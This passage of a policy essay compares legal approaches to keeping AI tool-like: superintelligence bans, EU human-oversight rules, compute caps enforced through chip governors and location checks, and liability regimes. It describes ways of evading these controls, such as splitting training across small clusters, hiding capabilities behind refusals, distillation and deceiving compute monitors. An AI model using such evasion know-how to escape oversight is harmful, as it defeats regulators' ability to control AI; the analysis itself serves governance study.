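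In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) accepted that a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps for years, and called for a federal AI agency, but he opposed a permanent ban by the United States alone. He was responding to the announcement of 3 September, before the definitions were final, but the ban remained permanent. The bill would also direct the United States to seek international agreements, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. This only partly answers Marcus's objection, because the domestic ban would apply whether or not other countries agreed.

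Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" in the next Congress that would deal only with recursive self-improvement. Whoever drafts it would have to choose between the American wording, which covers any system that can greatly accelerate AI research, and something like the British clause 6, which covers only research that people don't approve stage by stage.

### European rules on human oversight

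European legislators have more experience writing rules about human control, though they had other dangers in mind. Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, a category that depends mostly on a system's purpose, such as screening job applicants, assessing credit or marking exams. Developers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

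Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU agreed this year to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that have separate safety rules, such as lifts and toys.

Article 14 generally requires only that a person be able to intervene, and a system may act thousands of times without anyone doing so. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a suspect out of a crowd by camera. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although governments may waive this for some police and border work. This rule comes closer than any other in the Act to requiring tool-like AI, because the system may only propose a match.

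The Act also requires that overseers remain aware of automation bias, although awareness alone doesn't prevent it.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, applies a test based on how a system is used. People have a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a loan or rejecting a job application would normally count. Companies may still automate such decisions if a contract requires it, a law permits it or the person explicitly consents. If the basis is contract or consent, the person can demand that a human review the decision.

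European data protection authorities anticipated that a company might try to get around the word "solely" by employing someone to click "confirm". Under their guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam applied similar reasoning to Uber, which had deactivated the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their role was little more than symbolic.

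The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency only calculated scores, and banks decided whether to lend. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the banks drew strongly on it. A system that only displays a number can therefore fall under Article 22 because of how other people use it. ControlAI reached the same result in clause 5, under which a person who only follows a system's directions doesn't count as controlling it.

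Britain has since put the idea into its own Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, under which a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Judges and regulators can evidently work with this kind of standard, but they have applied it to individual decisions about identifiable people, which leave a record and an injured party who can complain. If an agent takes 800 small steps in a day, there may be nobody with a reason to complain about any one of them.

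Legal scholars doubt that concepts from this earlier period fit agents. Lilian Edwards argued in *Regulating AI in Europe* (2022) that the drafters of the AI Act treated AI like a manufactured product, although many parties help deliver it and its effects depend on where it is used. Agents make the mismatch worse because Article 14 fits software that produces a score, which a person can interpret and disregard. An agent's output may be an email it has already sent, when it is too late for a person to disregard it.

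The Act also relies on a system's "intended purpose". Suppose a manager tells an office agent to fill a vacancy by Friday, and the agent decides to rank the applicants. Ranking applicants is a high-risk use under the Act, but neither the developer nor the manager chose it. A company that changes a system's purpose to a high-risk one takes on the developer's duties, but here the agent made the change.

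Noam Kolt raised a related problem in *Governing AI Agents* (2025). The law on human agents, such as employees and brokers, relies on incentives, monitoring and punishment, which may not work on software that makes decisions quickly, on a large scale and for reasons people can't interpret.

Amin Oueslati and Robin Staes-Polet of the nonprofit The Future Society offered a partial reply in *Ahead of the Curve* (2025). They concluded that the AI Act covers agents through its rules on general-purpose models and high-risk systems, even though its drafters did not have agents in mind. But this doesn't show that the law would favour a tool over an agent doing the same job, so the scholars' criticism stands on that point.

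### Four systems under the same tests

Four products show how much the tests' results differ. The *chat model* is a leading general model that only answers typed questions. The *coding assistant* is the same model with access to a company's code, and a programmer approves each command before it runs. The *hiring pipeline* is a compositional system in which one small model extracts each applicant's work history, another scores it, and a fixed rule rejects everyone below a cut-off without human review. The *research agent* is an end-to-end trained agent that receives a goal on Monday, runs AI experiments all week and reports on Friday.

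Suppose the general model and the research agent can each break into computer networks and contribute to AI research, while the hiring pipeline can do neither.

| Test | Chat model | Coding assistant | Hiring pipeline | Research agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act definition (construction) | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| UK draft, clause 5 (capability) | Covered if a novice can succeed by following its instructions | Covered if careless approval is enough | Not covered | Covered |
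| UK draft, clause 6 (use) | Not covered while people choose each stage | Not covered while people approve each stage | Not covered | Covered |
| US bill, first precursor (capability) | Covered if its advice greatly speeds up AI research | Covered if it greatly speeds up AI research | Not covered | Covered |
| AI Act, Article 14 (purpose) | Only in a high-risk use | Only in a high-risk use | Covered | Only in a high-risk use |
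| GDPR, Article 22 (use) | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |

The hiring pipeline is by far the least capable of the four, but it is the only one that clearly falls under the European rules on human control. The research agent falls under neither Article 14 nor Article 22, because experiments on software involve no decisions about people. These results are reasonable because the GDPR is meant to protect applicants from decisions nobody will answer for, while the two bills are meant to address a loss of control over very capable systems.

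Only clause 6 separates the products the way a supporter of tool-like AI would want. It covers the research agent but not the chat model or the coding assistant, although all three have similar abilities. But it applies only to AI research. The capability tests in the two bills tend to group all three together, so they give developers a reason to build weaker systems and little reason to build more controllable ones.

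Aguirre's three-property test would separate the chat model from the research agent, but it probably wouldn't separate the coding assistant from the research agent, because the assistant's approval step is easy to remove.

### The price of crossing the line

Under a use test, a user can change a product's status in seconds. If a coding assistant is doing AI research, a programmer who turns on automatic approval puts it in the same position as the research agent under clause 6.

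Moving in the other direction, from agent to tool, may take little more effort. The company that runs the research agent could divide the week into five "material stages" and have an employee approve a plan before each one. At two minutes per approval, that takes ten minutes a week. If a court decided that the same work had 500 material stages, the approvals would take nearly 17 hours. ControlAI's draft doesn't define a stage, so the time needed to comply could vary a hundredfold depending on how a judge interprets "material stages".

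The hiring company faces a similar choice. If the pipeline rejects 1,000 applicants, an employee who gives each one a token ten-second check needs less than three hours, which costs about €83 at €30 an hour. Reading each application for five minutes would take 83 hours and cost about €2,500.

Regulators can detect reviewers who approve an AI system's decisions without properly examining them. Log timestamps would reveal ten-second reviews, and a reviewer who never reversed a decision in 1,000 cases would attract suspicion. Neither measure is conclusive, since a good system might make very few decisions that need reversing. Planting faulty cases would test more directly whether reviewers catch errors. A statute could require companies to do this and report the results, but none of the provisions discussed here does.

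Moving a product across a capability line is harder, because the developer has to remove the capability itself. Under clause 13 of the British draft, ministers would have to require developers to filter their training data and to avoid rewarding behaviour that builds precursor skills. The requirements would also have to address abilities that transfer, as programming does to hacking. Complying could mean retraining a model from scratch.

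However, a developer can hide a capability much more easily than remove it. Companies routinely train models to refuse dangerous requests. A tester who asked such a model for a cyberattack might see only refusals, while a user who found the right wording, or retrained a downloaded copy, would get the attack. Sanders and Casar's first summary addressed this by including systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach human-level performance. That wording covers hidden capabilities, but it leaves the developer's legal position uncertain, because it depends on how skilled other people are at modifying the product.

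Scaffolds cause the same problem. A model that fails a hacking test by itself may pass once a customer adds a scaffold, such as memory, better software tools and a program that retries after each failure. If the law requires testing only the model, the company can sell the scaffold separately. Even if the law requires testing the two together, a customer may create the forbidden system after the sale.

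Testers also have to decide how often a system must succeed before it has a capability. Suppose a model breaks into a certain kind of network on one attempt in 100, and that attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − 0.99^*n*

If a model has a 1% chance of breaking in on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once is 63% over 100 attempts and more than 99% over 500. An attacker who can run 500 copies cheaply can therefore rely on it to break in, yet a laboratory that tested it ten times would most likely record no successes. ControlAI would let ministers set evaluation methods and thresholds by regulation. That is a sensible place for such details, but developers could not know how the criminal offence applied to them until those regulations existed.

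Tests of how a system was built are easy to evade when a different method gives the same product. If a law forbade reinforcement learning on whole tasks, a developer could train on halves of tasks and use a scaffold to join them. A rule that favoured compositional systems would give developers a reason to divide one agent into several programs that pass messages no person reads. Inspectors could check whether each program was narrow, but that would again be a test of capability.

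### Putting the test on the action

A law could avoid classifying systems by requiring a person's consent for particular actions, whatever software prepares them. Europe already does this for many online payments. Under the rules on "strong customer authentication", a bank must usually confirm the payer's identity in two independent ways, such as a registered phone and a fingerprint. Remote payments of up to €30 can go through without this check until the customer has made five in a row or spent €100.

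This rule applies to the trip agent when it tries to buy a €400 flight, because the bank may ask the traveller to confirm. The rule also applies to the approval assistant, but its customers already expect to confirm payments, so the agent loses more of its advantage. The agent's developer can't remove the step by rewriting a scaffold, since the check is in the bank's software. The bank can apply the rule without anyone deciding whether the product is autonomous, general or intelligent.

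This protection has gaps too. Customers can list trusted merchants for their bank to exempt, and someone who gives an agent control of their phone may also give it one of the two proofs of identity. People can also confirm payments without reading them.

The method's larger limitation is that it needs an independent gatekeeper between the decision and its effect. Banks play this role for payments, pharmacies for prescription drugs and land registries for property sales. An AI company that lets an agent run experiments on the company's own computers has no such gatekeeper, and automated AI research is the activity that both bills are most meant to stop.

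## Can limits on computing power keep AI tool-like?

An AI company can run experiments on its own computers without making payments that a bank could refuse, but it needs chips that very few firms can make. Advocates want to use this dependence as a checkpoint. Aguirre points out that software costs almost nothing to copy, crosses borders easily and can change instantly, but none of this is true of hardware. One Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures the vast majority of AI chips, and a handful of companies, including NVIDIA, AMD and Google, design them. Officials can count chips and calculate how many operations they perform, which is much easier than judging what a program can do.

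Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a company may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a leading model, but anyone with a copy can run it on a few. The best downloadable models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk. Governments therefore have their best chance of stopping a dangerous model before anyone trains it.

### Aguirre's caps and how to count towards them

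A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Researchers measure the size of a training run in total FLOP and the speed of a computer in FLOP per second. Aguirre proposes capping the total computation that goes into any AI output at 10^27 FLOP, and the speed at which a system runs at 10^20 FLOP per second. A system that exceeds either cap falls into RT-4, the prohibited tier.

Lower thresholds would bring supervision. Developers would register every training run above 10^25 FLOP and report the computation used by any model that exceeds 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second. Their reports would start as quarterly estimates, and eventually they would attach cryptographic proof to each output. A cluster of closely linked chips capable of 10^18 FLOP per second would also need regular permission from a remote "governor", which would see how much the cluster had computed and approve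 or deny requests for more. The chipmaker would be the governor by default, but several organisations could share the role.

Under the accounting rules in *Keep the Future Human*, a developer counts every computation that could have changed an output:

total = training of every network involved + preparation of their data + computation used to produce the output

This matters most for fine-tuning (training a finished model further) and distillation (training a small model on the outputs of a larger one). The examples below omit the relatively small amount of computation needed to prepare data and produce outputs.

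| How the company gets its model | What it must count |
|---|---|
| Fine-tunes an 8 × 10^26 FLOP model with another 10^24 | 8.01 × 10^26 |
| Distils an 8 × 10^26 model into a small one, using 10^25 | 8.1 × 10^26 |
| Distils two separate models of 6 × 10^26 each into a small one, using 10^25 | 1.21 × 10^27, over the cap |
| Trains ten versions with 2 × 10^26 each, and staff choose one | 2 × 10^26 |
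| Trains the same ten versions, and a program chooses one | Probably 2 × 10^27, over the cap |

The last two rows differ because Aguirre exempts discarded versions only if people decided which to discard.

These rules prevent a company from hiding a huge model behind a small copy, but would be hard to apply. The count stops only where a person has made a significant change to the input. If a developer collects a million web pages and an AI model wrote some of them, the developer should add that model's training to the total, but usually can't tell which pages those are. An inspector who visits the data centre where a company trained a small model can measure that training, but needs other evidence of where the training data came from.

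### The caps in chips and days

NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, the usual standard for comparing training speeds. The closer checks would therefore begin at about 1,000 H100s, and the cap of 10^20 FLOP per second would be reached at about 100,000.

For NVIDIA's newer B200, Aguirre puts the threshold for closer checks at about 100 chips, worth roughly $5 million. That count is right only for operations on 4-bit numbers, which the B200 processes about four times as fast as 16-bit ones. For 16-bit operations, the threshold is about 440 B200s and the speed cap is about 44,000. A law would have to specify which operations it counts, or companies could dispute the limits by a factor of four.

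At the maximum permitted speed, a cluster reaches the maximum permitted total in

10^27 / 10^20 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days

Chips rarely reach their rated speed. At 40% of that speed, the same run would take 289 days. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would need about 32 years to reach 10^27 FLOP even at full speed, so a company couldn't get past the cap by running a small cluster for longer.

Some data centres already exceed these figures. Lee (December 2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest could complete more than 20 GPT-4-scale runs a month. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, so the data centre could reach Aguirre's cap in ten or eleven weeks. Lee expected Colossus 2 to have more than double that capacity by the end of 2026 and so be able to reach the cap in less than six weeks. Microsoft's Fairwater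 site in Wisconsin, with capacity for over 225 runs a month by the end of 2027, could then reach it in a week.

When Aguirre chose a cap of 10^27 FLOP in March 2025, nobody had used that much computation to train a model. The largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings, xAI's Grok 4 from July 2025, used about half that amount. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run would have reached the cap about five months after Grok 4. Developers seldom publish these figures, but some current models probably exceed the cap.

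If developers don't have to report how much compute they used to train a model, outsiders have to infer it from the model's performance. To find models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI looked for ones that scored at least as well as models known to be above that threshold. This method will miss models that are above the threshold but perform badly, and it gets less reliable as developers learn to get the same performance from less compute.

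Two laws already set thresholds for training compute, but neither limits how much a developer may use. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer has extra duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

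| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | What happens above it | Time for 100,000 H100s to reach it at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The developer must assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents | 28 hours |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | 10^25 | Work pauses until a new department has staff and rules | 28 hours |
| Aguirre's registration | 10^25 | The developer registers the run | 28 hours |
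| California | 10^26 | The developer must report serious incidents, and large developers must also publish a safety plan | 12 days |
| Aguirre's cap | 10^27 | Training and use are illegal | 116 days |

Epoch AI identified Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A threshold that once covered only the largest models can therefore cover much of the industry within a few years.

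### Which hardware controls exist

Aguirre wants to enforce the caps through the chips. Many phones already contain a secret cryptographic key that proves their identity, and their makers can lock them remotely if they are stolen. AI chips could use the same technique in five ways.

| Mechanism | How it would work | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | The chip proves roughly where it is | In use on some NVIDIA chips |
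| Allow-listed connections | The chip can link only to chips on an approved list, which limits the size of a cluster | Proposed |
| Metered licence | The chip performs a set number of operations and then needs new permission | Proposed for AI chips; IBM and Intel sell pay-to-unlock features on other processors |
| Speed limit | A model can't run faster than a set rate | Proposed |
| Attested training | The hardware produces proof of the code, data and computation used to train a model | Partial: chips can prove their own integrity |

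Location checks rely on the speed of light. A station at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs it with its key and returns it. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within a millisecond of the message being sent, the chip is no more than 150 kilometres away. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but nothing can make it seem nearer. Each station's check places the chip within a circle around that station, and the overlap between several circles narrows down its position.

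In 2025, NVIDIA introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips. It covers more than 100,000 chips, about the number of H100s in a single cluster at Aguirre's speed cap. According to Wccftech, the tool was optional, showed which country a chip was operating in, and had no kill switch. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require the tool for non-US "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that NVIDIA gave no start date, and that according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, such checks are accurate to within about 20 miles at best.

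The US Congress may soon require something similar. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. On 4 December, Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, but it isn't yet law. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Act, said NVIDIA representatives had privately told him the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

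NVIDIA and Congress are trying to stop chips from being smuggled to China. A location check can show that a chip is in Texas, but not whether it is training a model, how large the model is or whether the model is an agent. Enforcing a cap on computing power therefore requires metering the chips' use.

If the governor issued licences for 10^23 FLOP at a time, a cluster running at the speed cap would use one up every 17 minutes. It would need 10,000 licences to reach 10^27 FLOP, and the governor could refuse to issue more at any point before then. The cluster would use licences just as quickly when answering customers' questions, so the governor would also need to know which operations were training. Barnett warns that companies or governments might learn to deceive the monitors.

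Companies could also divide a training run among clusters that are too small for the closer checks. A hundred clusters, each with 990 H100s and a speed just under 10^18 FLOP per second, would together be nearly as fast as one cluster at the cap. The run would still be illegal, but no governor would supervise it. Exchanging data over the internet slows such training, which gives some protection for now. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning needs fewer exchanges between machines, so the training that produces agents is the easiest to spread out. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size at which monitoring begins, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic.

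### How fast a fixed cap erodes

Programmers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the amount needed falls by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years

computation needed = computation needed today / *g*^*t*

Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which *g* was 2.5, and concedes that at this rate a cap "would not be a useful one for very long". Barnett reports estimates of *g* from 3 to 60 for AI more generally. The table shows when it would become legal to train a model that needs 10^28 FLOP today, ten times the cap. It also shows how far governments would have to lower the cap to keep the permitted level of capability constant for three years.

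| Computation needed falls each year by a factor of | A 10^28 FLOP model comes under the cap after | Cap needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.5 years | 6.4 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10^25 |
| 10 | 1 year | 10^24 |
| 60 | 7 months | 4.6 × 10^21 |

In the last row, a single H100 could complete the largest permitted run in less than two months, so enforcement through large data centres would be useless. It is very uncertain whether anyone could sustain that rate for three years, but the lower rates also leave governments little time.

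Aguirre's proposed international agency could lower the cap to compensate. But the cap covers a model's use as well as its training, so lowering it would outlaw older products. If the cap fell by a factor of three each year, then after three years a chat model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP would be illegal, while a newer model with the same abilities, trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, could still be sold. Customers would lose a familiar product with no gain in safety. The agency could exempt old models, but then it would have to make sure nobody trained them further.

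A cap might slow the improvement of algorithms, because researchers have to test new ideas on real training runs. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) finds that the effect would probably be small. Eight H100s would have been enough to develop about half of the innovations it catalogues. Barnett concludes that governments would probably have to restrict some AI research as well to hold back progress for more than a few months. That would be much more intrusive than counting chips, and Barnett expects it to work poorly once AI systems can do the research themselves.

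Cheaper hardware adds to the problem. Aguirre cites evidence that the cost of a given level of performance falls by about 30% a year. At that rate, a cluster that costs $5 million today would cost about $1.7 million in three years, so many more organisations could afford one large enough to require the closer checks.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends thresholds despite this, because regulators can measure computation objectively and act before a model exists. It recommends letting regulators revise the thresholds quickly, as the European Commission can without new legislation. The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker is more sceptical, and is quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) as calling the link between computation and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing".

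### Large tools and small agents

Even a cap that never eroded could forbid some tool-like systems and allow some agents, because computation measures the size of a system, not who makes its decisions. If LawZero trained its Predictor with 2 × 10^27 FLOP, the cap would forbid it, although the Predictor would only answer questions. A trip agent built on a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would be well within the cap.

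Aguirre largely accepts this. He calls computation a "very imperfect" proxy for capability, which is only a proxy for risk, and doubts that a cap would prevent dangerous AGI unless the cap was quite low. He wants a cap mainly as a backstop against runaway superintelligence, and relies on licences and liability to discourage autonomy. The agency he proposes could also raise the cap for systems with provable safety guarantees. Barnett would permit some training in narrow, safe fields, but that wouldn't help a general predictor such as LawZero's.

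Developers can use reinforcement learning to add a lot of autonomy with little computation. Until about September 2024, they typically used a hundred times as much computation on the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, as on everything afterwards. They then found better ways to train models to reason through problems. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that these methods let developers cut the computation used in the first stage roughly tenfold and still get the same performance.

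Suppose an older model took 10^26 FLOP in the first stage and 10^24 afterwards, for a total of 1.01 × 10^26, just above California's threshold. With the newer methods, a developer could match it using 10^25 FLOP in the first stage and 10^24 afterwards, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25, far below the threshold. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI did something similar with GPT-5, which probably used less training computation than GPT-4.5 but did better at coding and search, two of the main skills of today's agents. The tenfold reduction in first-stage computation is a rough estimate, since it comes from limited data and varies with the test.

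Fine-tuning a finished model takes even less computation, typically under 1% of what the original training used, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. If a company has a chat model at 9 × 10^26 FLOP and spends another 1% training it to book trips by itself, the total rises to 9.09 × 10^26. Aguirre's accounting includes the extra training, but the tool and the agent would both be legal.

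However, this kind of training may come to require much more computation. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers were increasing the computation for reasoning training tenfold every four months. At that rate, reasoning training that started at 1% of the first stage's computation would match the first stage after eight months, and any further increase would add substantially to the total that a cap limits. Epoch AI therefore expected developers to return to larger training runs. A cap would then limit how much reinforcement learning an agent could receive, but it would apply equally to a model that learned to answer mathematics questions and one that learned to run a business.

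Any threshold that counts only a model's own training has a serious gap, because a small agent can learn from a very large model, a process called distillation, and stay below the threshold. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* describes how distillation decouples a model's abilities from the size of its training run. Aguirre's rule closes this gap in principle by adding the larger model's total to the smaller one's. Proving that a developer used distillation is harder, particularly if the larger model belongs to another company and the developer obtained its answers through an ordinary customer account.

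The third way around a training threshold is to let a model reason for longer when it runs. *Beyond Training* (2026) treats this as a separate loophole, because longer reasoning improves results without additional training. The EU and California count only the computing power used in training. Aguirre's plan also counts the computing power used to run the model and limits its speed, so it appears to cover this case.

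In practice, his limits are far too high to affect one agent. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, a word or part of a word. Suppose an agent uses 200 billion parameters and produces 100 tokens a second:

2 × 200 billion × 100 = 4 × 10^13 FLOP per second

The speed cap would allow 2.5 million copies of this agent to work together, and even the threshold for closer checks would allow 25,000. In an eight-hour day, one copy would use about 10^18 FLOP, a billionth of the cap on total computation. Real clusters would support fewer copies than their rated speed suggests, because chips often wait for data from memory when they run a model. For this reason, a November 2026 index in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* compares chips by memory and connections as well as FLOP per second. At a tenth of the rated speed, the speed cap would still allow 250,000 copies.

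The speed cap is therefore a limit on very large teams of agents. Under Aguirre's definition, copies that work separately for different customers would be counted separately, while copies that exchange messages would be counted together, because each can change what the others produce. A company could stay within the limit by splitting a large team into groups and having an employee carry results between them, which would at least give the employee a chance to read those results.

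Regulators could lower the speed cap until it affected smaller teams, but *Beyond Training* argues that such rules also weaken over time. As models become more efficient, they need less computation to do the same work, so a limit that suits today's models will be too loose for later ones.

### Whether a cap limits what agents can do

Supporters of caps can reply that a law doesn't need to separate tools from agents if it keeps every system too weak to be dangerous. An agent can plan only as well as its model allows. If nobody may train a model above a certain size, a company can still improve its agents with reinforcement learning, scaffolds and long reasoning, but only up to a point.

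The industry's behaviour supports part of this reply. Companies would not spend billions on ever larger data centres if they could get the same abilities from small ones. Similarly, Epoch AI argued that OpenAI used a smaller model for GPT-5 because it was short of time and of computing power for experiments, and expected the next model to be larger. So a cap would probably hold back the most capable agents at any given moment.

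But the capability that a fixed cap allows rises every year as algorithms improve. At the rates in the table above, a model that needs ten times the permitted computing power today would fit under the cap in seven months to two and a half years. Aguirre acknowledges this and argues that the plan would buy "valuable time" for safety research and better institutions. The evidence that a cap would delay such models is much stronger than the evidence that it would block them permanently, unless governments keep lowering the cap or restrict research.

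The limit is also too high to protect tool-like products. Aguirre proposed a cap above every model that existed at the time, including GPT-4.5. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5, which already worked as a coding agent, with less computation than GPT-4.5, so a company could legally sell an agent at least as capable as GPT-5. Booking a trip is much easier than the hardest programming, so a cap, like a ban on superintelligence, would leave the trip agent on sale. A cap low enough to ban that agent would also ban many of the chat models that people now use as tools.

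A cap on computing power may even encourage developers to build agents. When developers can't make a model larger, they have more reason to use the methods that improve it most per operation, which since 2024 have included reinforcement learning and long reasoning. These methods can improve a tool that only displays its answers, but developers also use them to teach a model to complete long tasks by itself.

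In principle, governments could correct for this by setting a lower cap on computation for reinforcement learning with long tasks than for learning to predict text. Attested training would let a developer prove which code it ran and how much computation each stage used. But developers could evade the lower cap by splitting up the tasks, just as they could evade a ban on training with whole tasks.

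## Can liability and government purchasing make the safer design pay?

A company that stays under every compute cap can still choose to build an agent because it expects an agent to earn more than a tool. Liability and government purchasing leave that choice to the company but change how much each product earns. If developers have to pay for accidents, they have a reason to choose the design that causes fewer of them. Public contracts also give them a reason to build what government buyers ask for.

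### Aguirre's liability scheme

People who sue over an accident usually have to prove that somebody was careless. Under strict liability, the defendant pays even if it took every precaution. American courts apply strict liability to activities they consider "abnormally dangerous", such as blasting with dynamite, because care can't remove all the danger. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?* that the law should treat developing the most advanced AI the same way.

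*Keep the Future Human* proposes strict liability for anyone who creates or operates a system that is highly autonomous, general and capable. The liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could collect the full amount from any responsible company, and the companies would then divide the cost among themselves. For example, if a start-up built an agent on a large developer's model and the agent did serious damage that the start-up couldn't pay for, the victims could recover everything from the large developer.

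Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and could face criminal charges in the worst cases. Courts could also order a company to stop developing a system that posed a high risk to the public, even before any accident had occurred.

Developers could escape strict liability through any of five safe harbours, which would return them to the ordinary rules on fault.

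| Safe harbour | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|
| Small | Training and running computation at least ten times below Aguirre's caps, so no more than 10^26 FLOP and 10^19 FLOP per second |
| Weak | Roughly, performance below that of human experts at the tasks it is for |
| Narrow | A fixed and quite limited set of tasks that the developer designed and trained it for |
| Passive | Very little ability to act or complete complex tasks without direct human control, even after modest changes |
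| Controllable | A proof of safety, or an analysis that puts the expected harm at a negligible level |

A developer needs only credible estimates of computation to qualify for the "small" safe harbour. To qualify for the others, it can submit a safety case to an agency or an accredited auditor.

Only the "passive" safe harbour rewards a developer specifically for keeping a person in charge. The approval assistant might not qualify for it, because removing its payment button is a modest change. A trip agent built on a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would qualify as small. The two products would then compete under the same liability rules, as they do now.

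The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (July 2026), a model bill for US states, leaves out autonomy. It would make developers strictly liable when a model causes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. It would apply to developers who have used more than 10^26 FLOP in a training run, if their model can work in at least two fields of mental activity and is capable of harm on that scale. According to the institute's summary, "narrow, single-task tools are excluded", but the full text is less clear because the exclusion refers to a "high-capability AI model", a term the bill never defines.

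Under this bill, a chat model and an agent built on it would carry the same liability, and a developer could not argue in its defence that the system had acted autonomously. The bill does not need to favour tools explicitly, because a developer who must pay for every catastrophe already gains by choosing the design least likely to cause one. This kind of liability therefore avoids having to define a tool, which is what makes prohibitions so hard to write, although Aguirre's safe harbours bring part of that problem back.

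The model bill has a different weakness. It exempts companies that "embed, wrap, orchestrate" someone else's model in a product or an agent, unless they are frontier developers themselves or share management with one. An exempt company would owe nothing under the act, even when it writes the scaffold and so decides whether a person approves each step. The model's developer would have to pay and could not pass the cost on by contract. The developer could still charge more to customers who build agents, or refuse to serve them, but it would first have to find out what they were building.

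### What existing law and pending bills cover

Senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025) in September 2025. The bill would let people harmed by an AI system sue its developer in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made the system unreasonably dangerous. The developer would be strictly liable for a defective product, even if it had "exercised all possible care".

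The bill is less strict than that phrase suggests. To prove a design defective, the claimant would normally have to show that the developer could have reduced a foreseeable risk by using a "reasonable alternative design". Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* traces this approach to a 1998 restatement of American product law, which made the test for defective design more like the test for negligence.

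However, the alternative-design test could be very useful for tool-like AI. Suppose an office agent deletes a company's customer records. The company could point to a rival product that does the same work but asks for approval before deleting anything. If the extra step takes only a few seconds and would have prevented the loss, a court could well find the agent defective. Each tool-like product on sale would make it easier to sue the makers of agents that lack the same precaution. The argument would be weak where approval slows the work considerably, because a jury might not consider that alternative reasonable.

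The bill would also bar developers from using contracts to waive customers' rights or unreasonably limit their own liability. If a developer were insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the business using its system could have to pay instead. Businesses would then have a reason to check whether their supplier could cover the damage from an accident. This bill will lapse in January 2027, like Sanders and Casar's, unless Congress passes it first.

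European law changes sooner. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defective product even if the claimant cannot prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts can consider its ability to learn after sale. If the technology makes a defect excessively hard to prove, a court may presume the defect once the claimant shows that one is likely.

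The directive has large gaps. It covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses or damage to property used only for business. A traveller whose agent buys the wrong €400 ticket can't claim compensation under it, and neither can the company whose customer records were deleted. Manufacturers can also defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed that defence. A developer would use this defence when an agent fails in an entirely new way.

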